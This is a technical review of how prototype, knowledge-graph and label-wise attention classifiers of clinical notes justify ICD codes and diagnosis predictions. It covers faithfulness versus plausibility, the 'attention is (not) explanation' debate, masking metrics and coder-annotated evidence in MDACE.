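# Prototype and Knowledge-Graph Explanations for Neural Classifiers of Clinical Text

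## Clinical text classifiers and what a justification must show

A clinical text classifier reads a clinical note and assigns a score to each possible label (a diagnosis or procedure). Hospitals could use these models to fill in the codes for a bill or national register, or to warn a doctor about conditions that a new patient may turn out to have. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which produce scores without reasons, but someone still has to accept or reject each label. Researchers have therefore built systems that show a cited passage next to each label. This passage is the text from the note that the system presents as the reason for the label.

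Prototype classifiers compare the note with a learned typical case of each diagnosis and cite the words that resemble it. Knowledge-graph classifiers find passages by matching the note against a set of medical entities and the named relations between them, such as "drug treats disease". For either kind, we can ask whether the cited passage looks right to a clinician, whether it drove the model's score, and whether it helps the person making the decision. A system can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

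### Coding a finished stay, predicting from a new one

ICD coding is the task of labelling what the documents of a finished hospital stay record, using codes from the International Classification of Diseases. The World Health Organization maintains the classification, and hospitals use it for records, statistics and billing. According to *Automated clinical coding* (Dong, Falis and colleagues, 2022), a trained coder analyses the documents of the stay, locates candidate codes, assigns the best ones and verifies them. A coder in the Scottish health service handles about 60 cases a day, spending seven or eight minutes on each. In an example from *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025), a discharge summary describes a patient admitted with severe hypertension, and the mention of hypertension supports the code I10.

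Diagnosis prediction starts at the other end of the stay. The model sees only what doctors know on admission and must estimate which diagnoses the hospital will have recorded by discharge. van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, set up the task in this form. They contrast it with coding, where a model extracts diseases directly from the text; a prediction model has to infer them from symptoms and patient history. Take an invented note of four sentences:

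> Struck by car. Unconscious for six minutes. On warfarin. No fever.

The label is intracerebral haemorrhage, or bleeding inside the brain. A doctor would worry about it at once because the patient lost consciousness after a violent accident and takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting and makes any bleeding harder to stop. The absence of fever is almost irrelevant. "Unconscious for six minutes" and "On warfarin" are therefore good passages to cite for diagnosis prediction.

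The same words do not justify this label for ICD coding, because the note records no haemorrhage, only reasons to look for one. A billing code means that a condition was present or that a procedure took place, and the record has to document it. The official US rules are the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), which come from two federal bodies, the National Center for Health Statistics and the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. Under these rules, a physician or other qualified practitioner is legally accountable for establishing the diagnosis, and accurate coding depends on complete documentation in the record. US health-privacy and insurance law (HIPAA) requires coders to follow them. A coder with only the four sentences above would have to wait for a physician's diagnosis.

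Evidence that documents a diagnosis is easy to confuse with evidence that predicts it, because some risk factors have their own codes. Beckh and colleagues studied MDACE, a set of hospital records in which professional coders marked the evidence for each code, and found "former smoker" among the passages marked for Z87.891, personal history of nicotine dependence. The phrase fully documents that code. Because past smoking also raises the odds of lung cancer, the phrase could reasonably help explain a model's prediction of that diagnosis, but a coder could not use it to bill for lung cancer. A passage can also contain too little information to support even the right code. For one patient who had smoked a pack a day for seven years, Beckh and colleagues found that the coder had marked only the words "in the distant past", which support nothing without the rest of the sentence.

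In the available data, the two tasks overlap more than their definitions suggest. van Aken and colleagues found that admission notes already mention most of the diseases that the hospital later coded, mainly because many are chronic. They then scored their model separately on mentioned and unmentioned diagnoses using AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the diagnosis above a random patient without it (guessing gives 50%). The model reached 87.10% on mentioned diagnoses and 82.35% on unmentioned ones, so it does seem to infer diagnoses and not only copy them. But the text cited for a "predicted" diagnosis may simply be the place where the note names the disease, which is ideal for a coder but of little use as a warning to the doctor who wrote the note.

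### One hospital's records

Most research on both tasks uses MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) report 38,597 adult patients and 49,785 hospital admissions between 2001 and 2012 in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*. They removed identifying details and shifted the dates. The labels are codes from ICD-9, the ninth revision of the classification, which the hospital recorded primarily for billing and administration. The patients were very sick; 11.5% died in hospital, and the primary diagnosis for more than a third of stays was a circulatory disease. A successor, MIMIC-IV, covers about 546,000 hospitalisations, according to *M3*, a 2026 paper on conversational access to clinical data. *A Unified Review of Deep Learning for Automated Medical Coding* (2022) recommends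 MIMIC-IV's notes as a testbed for newer models.

A coding model usually reads the discharge summary, which condenses the whole stay into one document. For prediction, van Aken and colleagues cut discharge summaries down to the sections whose contents a doctor would know on admission, such as chief complaint, medical history and physical exam. This gave them 48,745 notes of about 400 words each. Some of the admission sections still contained phrases like "patient deceased", which they had to filter out before using the notes to predict deaths.

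The number of labels sets this problem apart from most text classification. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) counted 8,921 codes in the discharge-summary data, 6,918 for diagnoses and 2,003 for procedures. They trained on 47,724 summaries with an average of 15.9 codes each. Van Aken and colleagues merged the diagnosis codes into 1,266 broader three-digit groups for prediction. The classification keeps growing, and Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide* gives a count of 74,879 diagnosis codes for the current US version.

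A few codes occur very often and thousands hardly ever do, a pattern known as a long tail. Dong and colleagues report that around 5,000 codes appear fewer than ten times in the MIMIC-III training data. The usual measure of performance is F1, which combines precision (how many of the assigned codes are right) with recall (how many of the right codes the model assigns). Mullenbach and colleagues illustrate how the long tail affects this measure with a hypothetical system that is perfect on the 500 most common codes and ignores the rest. It scores 0.842 out of 1 on micro-F1, which pools all the decisions, but only 0.052 on macro-F1, which is computed for each code and then averaged over codes. In *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding*, Tangudomkit, Chairat and Chaichulee (2026) reviewed 24 studies and found that macro-F1 was still consistently lower than micro-F1 wherever a study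 reported both. The long tail also poses a problem for explanations, because a model that has seen a diagnosis five times has very little evidence of what a typical case looks like.

The codes are also an unreliable record of what the patients had. In *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020) point out that nobody had validated the codes a second time, and estimate that the most frequent ones are under-coded by up to 35%. Doctors who reviewed 20 of van Aken and colleagues' test cases found that 60% were partly under-coded. In 85%, the model had made at least one "false" prediction that the doctors considered medically reasonable. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model may support a label by citing a good passage about a condition that the patient had and the hospital never coded, and the test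 will still count the label as an error.

### From note to score

The software first cuts the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. An encoder, the part of the network that processes the text, then recomputes each list using the tokens around it. The result is a token vector, a point in an internal space that often has several hundred dimensions. Its position depends on the word and its context. Context is essential because clinical shorthand can be ambiguous. *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the prototype classifier ProtoPatient, gives the example of "SBP", which can stand for systolic blood pressure or for spontaneous bacterial peritonitis, an abdominal infection. A good encoder places the two uses at different points.

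Many Transformer-based encoders accept at most 512 tokens, while the discharge summaries in MIMIC-III average about 1,500. If developers cut off the excess, the removed text cannot affect the score or be a reason for it.

In the simplest design the model next condenses all the token vectors into a single vector $v$ for the note, for example by averaging them. It then computes a score for each label $\ell$:

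$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sigma(\beta_\ell^{\top} v + b_\ell)$$

Here $\beta_\ell$ is a list of weights the model has learned for that label, $b_\ell$ is a learned offset, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the expression in brackets is 2, the score is 0.88; if it is −3, the score is 0.05. The system assigns every label whose score exceeds some threshold. This is multi-label classification, meaning that the system decides on each label separately, so the scores need not add up to 1, and one patient can receive sixteen codes or none.

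The formula does not link the score to particular words, because the encoder mixes information between neighbouring tokens and the averaging mixes it again. If the invented note scores 0.88 for intracerebral haemorrhage, a reader cannot tell from the score whether "On warfarin" or "No fever" produced it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, which for a classifier means the computation that produced the score. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. For cited passages, researchers commonly measure plausibility by how well the passages match those a human expert would cite.

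A classifier might give the invented note a high score for intracerebral haemorrhage almost entirely because it contains "No fever". This could happen if the trauma team at the training hospital habitually wrote those words and other teams did not. An explanation that cites "Unconscious for six minutes" and "On warfarin" would then be plausible, because doctors would agree with it, but unfaithful, because those words had little or no effect on the score. An explanation that cites "No fever" would be faithful but implausible. It would also be more useful, because a doctor who saw it would know to distrust the score.

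Classifiers do take shortcuts of this sort. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a chest X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of machine rather than the state of the patient's lungs. In clinical text, the 2021 error analysis by van Aken and colleagues found notes in which the model treated "abstinent from alcohol" as a sign of alcohol dependence syndrome. A faithful citation would show the doctor exactly those three words, and the doctor would see the mistake immediately.

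If faithfulness and plausibility can diverge like this, clinicians cannot test for faithfulness by rating explanations. Their ratings measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the more sensible-looking highlights accompany the correct outputs, even though the highlights misrepresent how the model reached every decision. Usefulness therefore needs a separate test.

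### Explaining afterwards, or building the explanation in

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that runs after the model has made its prediction. LIME, one of the methods in Tangudomkit and colleagues' survey, fits a simple substitute model that approximates the classifier's behaviour around a single case. The alternative is to design the classifier itself so that people can follow how it works.

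Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for using inherently interpretable models instead of post-hoc explanations when the stakes are high. She reasons that if a post-hoc explanation matched the original model everywhere, it would be equal to that model, and nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. An explanation model that agrees with the classifier in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell whether a given case is one of them.

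A simpler model that matches a classifier's predictions does not necessarily explain them, because two models can reach the same outputs from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS's outputs, found that race mattered in that model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may well not depend on race, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. That correlation allows a simpler model to use race to mimic a score that does not use it. Highlighting the input is also inadequate, because it shows which parts of the input a network used but not how it used them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky produces essentially the same heat map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

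Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth, and for some data she has good evidence. Three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predict rearrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which uses 130-odd factors. She also argues more generally that when a dataset allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, at least one of them is likely to be simple. But her case is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, and a discharge summary is more like a photograph, because the network has to build its own representation of the raw material. For photographs, her evidence is a type of network that compares parts of a bird picture with learned prototypical parts, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities to score each species. She reports that these networks are roughly as accurate as the ordinary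 networks from which they were derived. Since each score is the sum of the weighted similarities, showing them to the user shows the calculation, or at least its last step.

Jacovi and Goldberg are less sure that a model's design can guarantee faithful explanations. They warn that inherent interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise", and that such models must pass the same tests as post-hoc methods. Their example is attention, a mechanism that weights the words of the input. Researchers had treated it as inherently interpretable until several studies cast doubt on its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to the all-or-nothing standard behind Rudin's 90% argument. They argue that any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample, and that it is more useful to establish how faithful a method is, for which models and on which kinds of input.

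Their warning applies to clinical notes. A prototype classifier for text measures similarity between vectors computed by an encoder, but the user sees words. Only experiments can show whether two passages with similar vectors are also alike in a way a doctor would recognise.

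## How label-wise attention picks out passages

Label-wise attention computes a separate weighted average of the note's token vectors for each label, rather than one average for the whole note. A system can show the words with the highest weights as its cited passage. Most prototype and knowledge-graph classifiers get their citations from some version of label-wise attention.

### CAML

The standard example is CAML (Convolutional Attention for Multi-Label classification), which Mullenbach and colleagues built to assign codes to the MIMIC-III discharge summaries. They conjectured that the evidence for a code is in a short snippet that could be anywhere in the document, and that different codes need different snippets.

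CAML first looks up 100 numbers for each word. A convolutional filter then slides along the text and combines ten neighbouring words at a time into a vector of 50 numbers:

$$h_n = g(W_c * x_{n:n+k-1} + b_c)$$

Here $x_{n:n+k-1}$ stands for the $k = 10$ words starting at position $n$, $W_c$ and $b_c$ are learned numbers, $*$ is the convolution, and $g$ is a simple nonlinear function. So each $h_n$ describes a ten-word window.

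Each label $\ell$ has its own learned label vector $u_\ell$. The model takes the dot product of $u_\ell$ with every $h_n$, which is large when the two point in a similar direction, and turns the results into weights with the softmax function:

$$\alpha_{\ell,n} = \frac{\exp(u_\ell^{\top} h_n)}{\sum_m \exp(u_\ell^{\top} h_m)}$$

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. The model uses them to form a summary vector for this label alone:

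$$v_\ell = \sum_n \alpha_{\ell,n} h_n$$

It then scores this vector as the simplest design scores its plain average, with $\sigma(\beta_\ell^{\top} v_\ell + b_\ell)$.

The training data list the codes for each stay but do not mark any passages, so training adjusts $u_\ell$ only to produce weights that improve the scores. To extract a passage for a code, Mullenbach and colleagues took the position with the largest weight. They then had a physician rate the results, showing four words from that position with five words of context on either side. For "aneurysm of other visceral artery", the snippet included "right hepatic artery branch pseudoaneurysm".

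Attention also made the model more accurate. CAML reached a micro-F1 of 0.539, compared with 0.419 for a convolutional network that kept only the largest value in each dimension of the $h_n$. The convolutional network scored lower even though it had about 60% more parameters. Macro-F1 rose from 0.042 to 0.088, which is still very low.

### The invented note, worked through

Suppose each of the four sentences in the invented note has a single vector of two numbers, and the label vector for intracerebral haemorrhage is $u = (1, 0)$.

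| Passage | Vector | Dot product with $u$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struck by car | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.61 |
| Unconscious for six minutes | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.22 |
| On warfarin | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.08 |
| No fever | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.08 |

The exponentials of the dot products are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11. Dividing each by this total gives the weights. The summary vector is 0.61 × (2, 0) + 0.22 × (1, 1) + 0.08 × (0, 1) + 0.08 × (0, 0), or about (1.45, 0.31). If the scoring vector is $\beta = (1, 1)$ and the offset is 0.25, the expression inside $\sigma$ is about 2.0 and the score is 0.88. The system would cite "Struck by car".

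### From convolution to transformers

Later coding models kept this layer and changed the encoder beneath it. *PLM-ICD* (Huang, Tsai and Chen, 2022) used a transformer pretrained on biomedical and clinical text. A transformer recomputes each token's vector as a mixture of the other tokens' vectors, using attention weights that are separate from the label-wise weights. Because this transformer could not take a whole discharge summary at once, *PLM-ICD* split each note into segments of 128 tokens, encoded each segment separately, and joined the token vectors into one list of up to 3,072. Label-wise attention then ran over the whole list.

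They took their attention formula from an earlier model called LAAT, which transforms each token vector before comparing it with the label:

$$\alpha_{\ell,n} = \operatorname{softmax}_n\big(w_\ell^{\top} \tanh(V h_n)\big)$$

The matrix $V$ is the same for all labels, and $w_\ell$ has the same role as CAML's $u_\ell$. PLM-ICD reached a micro-F1 of 0.598 with this formula and 0.581 with CAML's. When Huang and colleagues replaced label-wise attention with an average of one summary vector per segment, micro-F1 fell from 0.598 to 0.480 and macro-F1 from 0.104 to 0.046. Label-wise attention therefore improves the model's predictions, whatever its value as an explanation.

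A hierarchical version, HiLAT, applies attention twice. Liu, Perez-Concha and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Label-wise Attention Transformer Model for Explainable ICD Coding*, split each summary into ten chunks of 510 tokens. For each label, the model weights the tokens within each chunk, then weights the chunks. A token's overall weight is the product of the two, so a token with weight 0.2 in a chunk with weight 0.5 ends up with 0.1. The chunk weights are needed because softmax makes the token weights in every chunk sum to 1, even if the chunk contains nothing relevant. When a word is split into several tokens, the display adds up their weights.

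Some of HiLAT's highlights expose mistakes. The model assigned the code for acute respiratory failure when the patient's coder had not, and highlighted "dyspnea" (shortness of breath), which does not justify the code by itself. It assigned the code for severe sepsis after highlighting "possible septic physiology", apparently without accounting for "possible". The model also correctly predicted a code for tube feeding, but Liu and colleagues found that the highlighted text did not meaningfully explain the prediction.

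### Why a high weight need not mean that the words mattered

The label vector $u_\ell$ determines the weights, but a different vector, $\beta_\ell$, determines the score. Putting the two formulas together gives

$$\beta_\ell^{\top} v_\ell + b_\ell = b_\ell + \sum_n \alpha_{\ell,n}\,(\beta_\ell^{\top} h_n)$$

so a passage contributes its weight multiplied by $\beta_\ell^{\top} h_n$. In the worked example, "On warfarin" and "No fever" have the same weight, but the first adds 0.08 to the sum and the second adds nothing, because its vector is zero. Among the repairs to attention that *Order in the Court* (2021) lists is a method that takes the size of the vectors into account as well as the weights.

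The gap can be much larger than this. If the scoring vector is changed to $\beta = (0, 3)$ and the rest of the example stays the same, "Struck by car" still has a weight of 0.61 and is still the cited passage, but it contributes nothing to the sum. The note scores 0.76. Deleting "Struck by car" while leaving the other vectors unchanged shifts its weight to the remaining passages and raises the score to 0.93, so the cited passage was lowering the score. There is some reason to expect training to align $u_\ell$ and $\beta_\ell$, since both are used to compute the same score, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

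Softmax also makes the attention weights sum to 1 for every label, including the thousands that the model rejects, so even a rejected code has a top-weighted passage.

A separate problem is that $h_n$ also carries information about the words around position $n$. In CAML it covers ten words. In PLM-ICD it can draw on anything in the same 128-token segment, and in HiLAT on anything in the same 512-token chunk. A transformer could use the vector for a nearby full stop to store the fact that a patient takes warfarin. If the weight then fell on the full stop, the highlight would be in the wrong place even though the model had used the right fact.

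*Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024) reports a case where label-wise attention highlighted the word "and" for the code for postoperative wound infection. "And" is a stop word, a common function word that carries little meaning. Stop words can still help a model. Liu and colleagues found that deleting them lowered HiLAT's micro-F1 by 0.013 on the 50 most common codes. Lists of stop words often include "no" and "not", which may account for some of the drop.

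### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the words with high weights are responsible for a model's output. If they are, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. Two of their tasks used MIMIC-III discharge summaries, one to recognise whether a stay had the code for diabetes and the other to tell chronic from acute anaemia. Their main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text both forwards and backwards, so each token's vector can contain information from the entire note.

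For the first test, they ranked the words of each note by attention weight, by gradient (how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word's input), and by how much the output changed when they removed the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Attention agreed only modestly with the other two measures, averaging 0.40 to 0.45 for diabetes and 0.46 to 0.47 for anaemia. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word in isolation, agreement with the gradient rose to 0.75 and 0.77. Both models used attention, so the LSTM's mixing of neighbouring words probably explains much of the difference.

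In the second test, Jain and Wallace froze the token vectors and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights at random, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the model had put most of its attention on "waste". Moving the weight to "was" left the score at 0.01. They found that such substitutes very often exist, and concluded that a heat map of the original weights is misleading.

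In the invented note, for example, "Struck by car" and "Unconscious for six minutes" both give $\beta^{\top} h = 2$ when $\beta = (1, 1)$. Swapping their weights therefore changes the citation to "Unconscious for six minutes" but leaves the score at exactly 0.88.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first test but disputed the second. (Wiegreffe was also one of CAML's creators.) They argue that a trained model's attention weights can't be set freely, because they come from parameters learned together with the rest of the model. In the invented note, for example, no label vector $u$ could produce the swapped weights from those four passage vectors. They also argue that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, so finding a second one does not refute the first.

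They proposed four tests of their own, again with LSTMs:

- **Uniform weights.** They forced the model to weight all words equally. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on anaemia, but hardly moved on two sets of news articles. Where a model does not need attention, they argue, its weights cannot settle the question.
- **Random restarts.** They trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights already varied a lot from copy to copy, which makes the substitutes that Jain and Wallace found look less remarkable.
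- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole model to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. On a scale of difference that runs from 0 to 0.69, the adversary reached 0.41 on diabetes and 0.48 on anaemia without losing any F1.
- **Weights as a guide.** They gave fixed weights to a simple network that handles each word in isolation. On diabetes it scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned for itself, and 0.753 with the LSTM's weights. With an adversary's weights it managed only 0.503.

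Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude from the last result that trained attention captures something real about which words matter, and that the adversary's weights do not. The diabetes figures support the claim about trained attention better than the claim about the adversary. The adversary in that comparison was more extreme, and its own F1 had already dropped to 0.690, so some of the failure may come from a worse model. On anaemia, the adversary's weights guided the simple network as well as the original weights did (0.932 against 0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this partly to the mix of cases and partly to positive clinical notes tending to contain a few highly indicative words, which an adversary can't easily avoid.

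That last point is mildly encouraging for clinical citations, because if "diabetes" appears three times in a note, a model has few other places to put its weight. But the adversaries show that two models can give nearly the same predictions with clearly different highlights, so a highlight may not be a faithful account. Wiegreffe and Pinter say their results should give pause to researchers looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". Neither side tested transformers or tasks with thousands of labels.

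Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, studied attention in clinical text, using two collections of electronic records and four prediction tasks. They found that models needed attention to predict competitively, but that it was "decidedly less clear" whether the weights offered meaningful support for the predictions. PLM-ICD performs much worse without label-wise attention, which fits the first finding but doesn't show whether the weights support the predictions.

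In their 2026 review, Tangudomkit and colleagues still describe the faithfulness of attention as debated. Many researchers now test highlights instead of arguing about them in general. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) checks its attention weights on legal texts by deleting the sentences with the highest weights and observing how the predictions change. Serrano and Smith had deleted words in a similar way in 2019. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), they found that combining each attention weight with its gradient predicted a word's importance better than the weight alone. AttInGrad later applied this idea to medical coding.

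### Looking inside the highlighted token

Wu and colleagues took a different approach to the highlighted "and". They suspected that the token's vector contained medical information from its context, and tried to read it out with dictionary learning. The idea is that a network represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so each vector is a blend of several concepts. A second, small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to separate them. It rewrites each token vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary:

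$$x \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i h_i$$

The symbol $h_i$ now denotes a dictionary entry (a direction in the model's internal space), $f_i$ is how strongly that entry is active in this token, and $b_d$ is a fixed offset. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the $f_i$. The penalty drives most of the $f_i$ to zero. Wu and colleagues trained a dictionary of 6,144 entries on token vectors from a PLM-ICD model.

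To find an entry's effect, they subtract it from a token's vector ($x - f_i h_i$), rerun the rest of the model, and record which codes lose the most probability. They also list the tokens in which the entry is most active. For a new note, label-wise attention picks the tokens as before, and the dictionary shows which entries those tokens contain. The "and" contained an entry associated with wounds failing to heal.

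They then repeated this for 12,891 stop words that attention had highlighted, checking whether the code was among the ten most closely tied to one of the token's strongest dictionary entries. It was for 91% of the stop words, compared with 37% when random directions replaced the dictionary and 61% when the raw dimensions of the token vector did. The test is fairly lenient, since random directions pass it 37% of the time, but the gap is large. In many cases the stop word's vector probably did carry information relevant to the code, and the highlight was uninformative only because the reader sees the word and not the vector.

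The evidence that the dictionary gives a better account of the model's computation is weaker. Subtracting the highlighted tokens' dictionary entries lowered the top code's probability by 0.837 on average and shifted the other codes' probabilities by a combined 2.568. Removing the tokens' entire vectors lowered the top code's probability by 0.834 and shifted the others by 2.640, so the dictionary was barely more selective. When Wu and colleagues kept only the dictionary entries, random vectors preserved the predictions at least as well. They leave this result as an open question.

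The entries are also hard for people to understand. A physician and a medical scientist in training saw four tokens that strongly activated an entry and one unrelated token, and had to pick out the unrelated one. They succeeded for 49% of the entries they tried, or 56% with a variant of the autoencoder. Guessing would give 20%, but they succeeded for 44% of random directions. Some entries had an obvious theme, such as atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), but neither expert could find a theme in others.

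## How to test whether a cited passage is the real reason

Researchers can test a citation by changing the note and running the classifier again. If the cited passage produced the score, removing it should lower the score, and keeping only that passage should leave the score roughly unchanged. These tests measure faithfulness, so nobody has to judge which passage is medically right. To measure plausibility, researchers need passages that experts have marked.

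### Removing the passage, or keeping only the passage

Let $\hat{y}_\ell(x)$ be the score for label $\ell$ on note $x$, and let $r$ be the cited passage. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the passage disappears from the note:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \hat{y}_\ell(x) - \hat{y}_\ell(x \setminus r)$$

Sufficiency is the fall when everything except the passage disappears:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \hat{y}_\ell(x) - \hat{y}_\ell(r)$$

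Suppose a note scores 0.90 for intracerebral haemorrhage and the system cites "On warfarin". The note scores 0.40 without those words, and the words score 0.85 on their own. Comprehensiveness is then 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful citation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, so this one does well on both. (The second name is confusing, because a *low* sufficiency means that the passage nearly suffices.)

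Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each mislead when read alone. A discharge summary may mention diabetes four times. Deleting the one mention that the system cites will barely change the score if the model can use the other three, so comprehensiveness will be close to zero even though the model relies on the word. Conversely, if the model needs both the accident and the warfarin, removing either one lowers the score a lot, but neither is enough by itself. A system that cites the whole note gets a perfect sufficiency score of zero without explaining anything, so a fair comparison has to limit how many words each method may cite.

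### Masking word by word

Any single limit is arbitrary, so researchers often rank all the words by their supposed importance and mask them one after another, replacing each with a placeholder token. Plotting the score against the number of masked words gives a perturbation curve. The average drop in the score along this curve is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

For example, two methods might choose the same three words but rank them differently. Masking the words one at a time in the first method's order lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.60, 0.40 and then 0.35, an average fall of 0.45 from the original score. The second method's order gives 0.85, 0.80 and 0.35, an average fall of 0.23. Both orders end at 0.35 because they mask the same words, but the first has a larger average fall because it puts the influential words at the top.

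Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, used this approach for medical coding. For comprehensiveness, they masked up to 100 of the highest-ranked tokens and averaged the drops in score. For sufficiency, they kept no more than 100. They set this limit because going through the whole note pushed comprehensiveness towards 1 and sufficiency towards 0, which made the methods hard to tell apart. They also divided each drop by the original score, so a drop from 0.90 to 0.40 counts as 0.56. If masking raised the score, they counted the drop as zero. This hides cases like "Struck by car" in the earlier worked example, where the cited passage lowered the score.

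### Why masking can mislead

If a classifier was trained only on complete discharge summaries, its training data included none in which 1,900 of 2,000 tokens were placeholders. Its score on such an input might fall because the input is unfamiliar, not because evidence was removed. Masking can also change what a sentence means. For example, masking "no" in "no haemorrhage" leaves a diagnosis of haemorrhage.

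A random ranking gives some idea of how much the strangeness of masked notes affects these tests. When Edin and colleagues masked up to 100 random tokens, the score fell by only 3% on average, so the placeholders themselves do little harm in the comprehensiveness test. When they kept no more than 100 random tokens, the score fell by 92%, which reflects both the lost evidence and the strangeness of the input. But it fell by only 17% when the best method chose which tokens to keep, so the model could evidently still use a nearly empty note if it contained the right words.

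Comparing different models is harder, because the curve depends on the model as well as on the explanation. If one model relies on a single mention of diabetes and another uses all four, the second model's curve will fall more slowly even if both rankings are perfect. Edin and colleagues call AOPC unsuitable for comparing models and cite another of their papers, which proposes a normalised version. For the same reason, they doubt two earlier studies' conclusion that training a model to resist small changes in its input makes its explanations more faithful.

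Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, compared CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD by removing the words with the highest attention weights and measuring the fall in precision among each model's top five or eight codes. LAAT's precision fell furthest. PLM-ICD's fell less, and on the older MIMIC-III data it fell even less than CAML's. Li and colleagues suggest that PLM-ICD's pretraining helps it recover the removed information from the remaining text, so its smaller fall may reflect a strength of the model rather than less faithful highlights. When they kept only the 200 most-attended tokens, PLM-ICD lost just 10% of its precision on the 50 most common codes and 25% on the full set. Precision counts only correct codes, so these results provide little evidence about the passages behind wrong ones.

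The same cautions apply to the masking test that van Aken and colleagues ran on ProtoPatient. Classifiers that use a knowledge graph also need tests that alter the graph.

### MDACE: what professional coders mark

In *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) released the first public dataset of medical codes with their evidence. It covers 302 MIMIC-III admissions and contains 9,499 marked passages, or evidence spans, averaging only about two tokens each.

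Two teams of two coders marked the evidence. The inpatient team, which specialised in coding hospital stays, covered all 302 admissions. The Profee team, which specialised in billing for doctors' professional fees, covered 52 of the same admissions. Coders normally stop looking once they have found enough evidence for a code. Cheng and colleagues let the inpatient team work this way and mark *sufficient* evidence, but asked the Profee team to mark *complete* evidence, meaning every passage that supports the code. ("Sufficient" here means enough for a coder and is unrelated to the masking measure.) The inpatient team marked about 13 spans per admission and the Profee team about 107.

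Scoring against the sufficient annotations unfairly penalises a system that cites the second mention of hypertension when the coder marked only the first. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report a position-independent score, which accepts the same words anywhere in the note. However, this score would wrongly count "hr" meaning "hour" as a match for "hr" meaning "heart rate".

One would expect the Profee team's complete evidence to include the inpatient team's sufficient evidence. Beckh and colleagues checked this on the 52 shared admissions, where the teams had 118 notes in common. In those notes they counted 1,602 codes as unique and 331 as identical. The inpatient team's evidence was a subset of the Profee team's for only 55 of the 331 identical codes. The different rules for the two kinds of billing explain some of the mismatch, but Beckh and colleagues still found less overlap than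 they had expected.

Coders on the same team also disagreed at first. Cheng and colleagues had both members of each team annotate the same three charts and measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.53 for the inpatient team and 0.24 for the Profee team. After the coders reviewed each other's work and a supervisor settled the remaining disputes, α rose to 0.97 and 0.96. The later figures show that coders can reach a consensus, but they don't show that two coders would mark the same words independently. Many of the initial disagreements were harmless, such as choosing the same evidence from different places in the chart. But a model that matches one coder's spans only moderately well may match them about as well as another coder would.

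### AttInGrad and robust training

The annotations can also serve as training data. Cheng and colleagues added a penalty that pushes a model's attention weights towards the marked spans, which raised the F1 between the model's cited tokens and the coders' tokens from 36.2% to 43.0%. But such annotations are expensive, and every new version of the code system requires new ones. Edin and colleagues tried to do equally well without them by improving both the model and the method that picks out the words.

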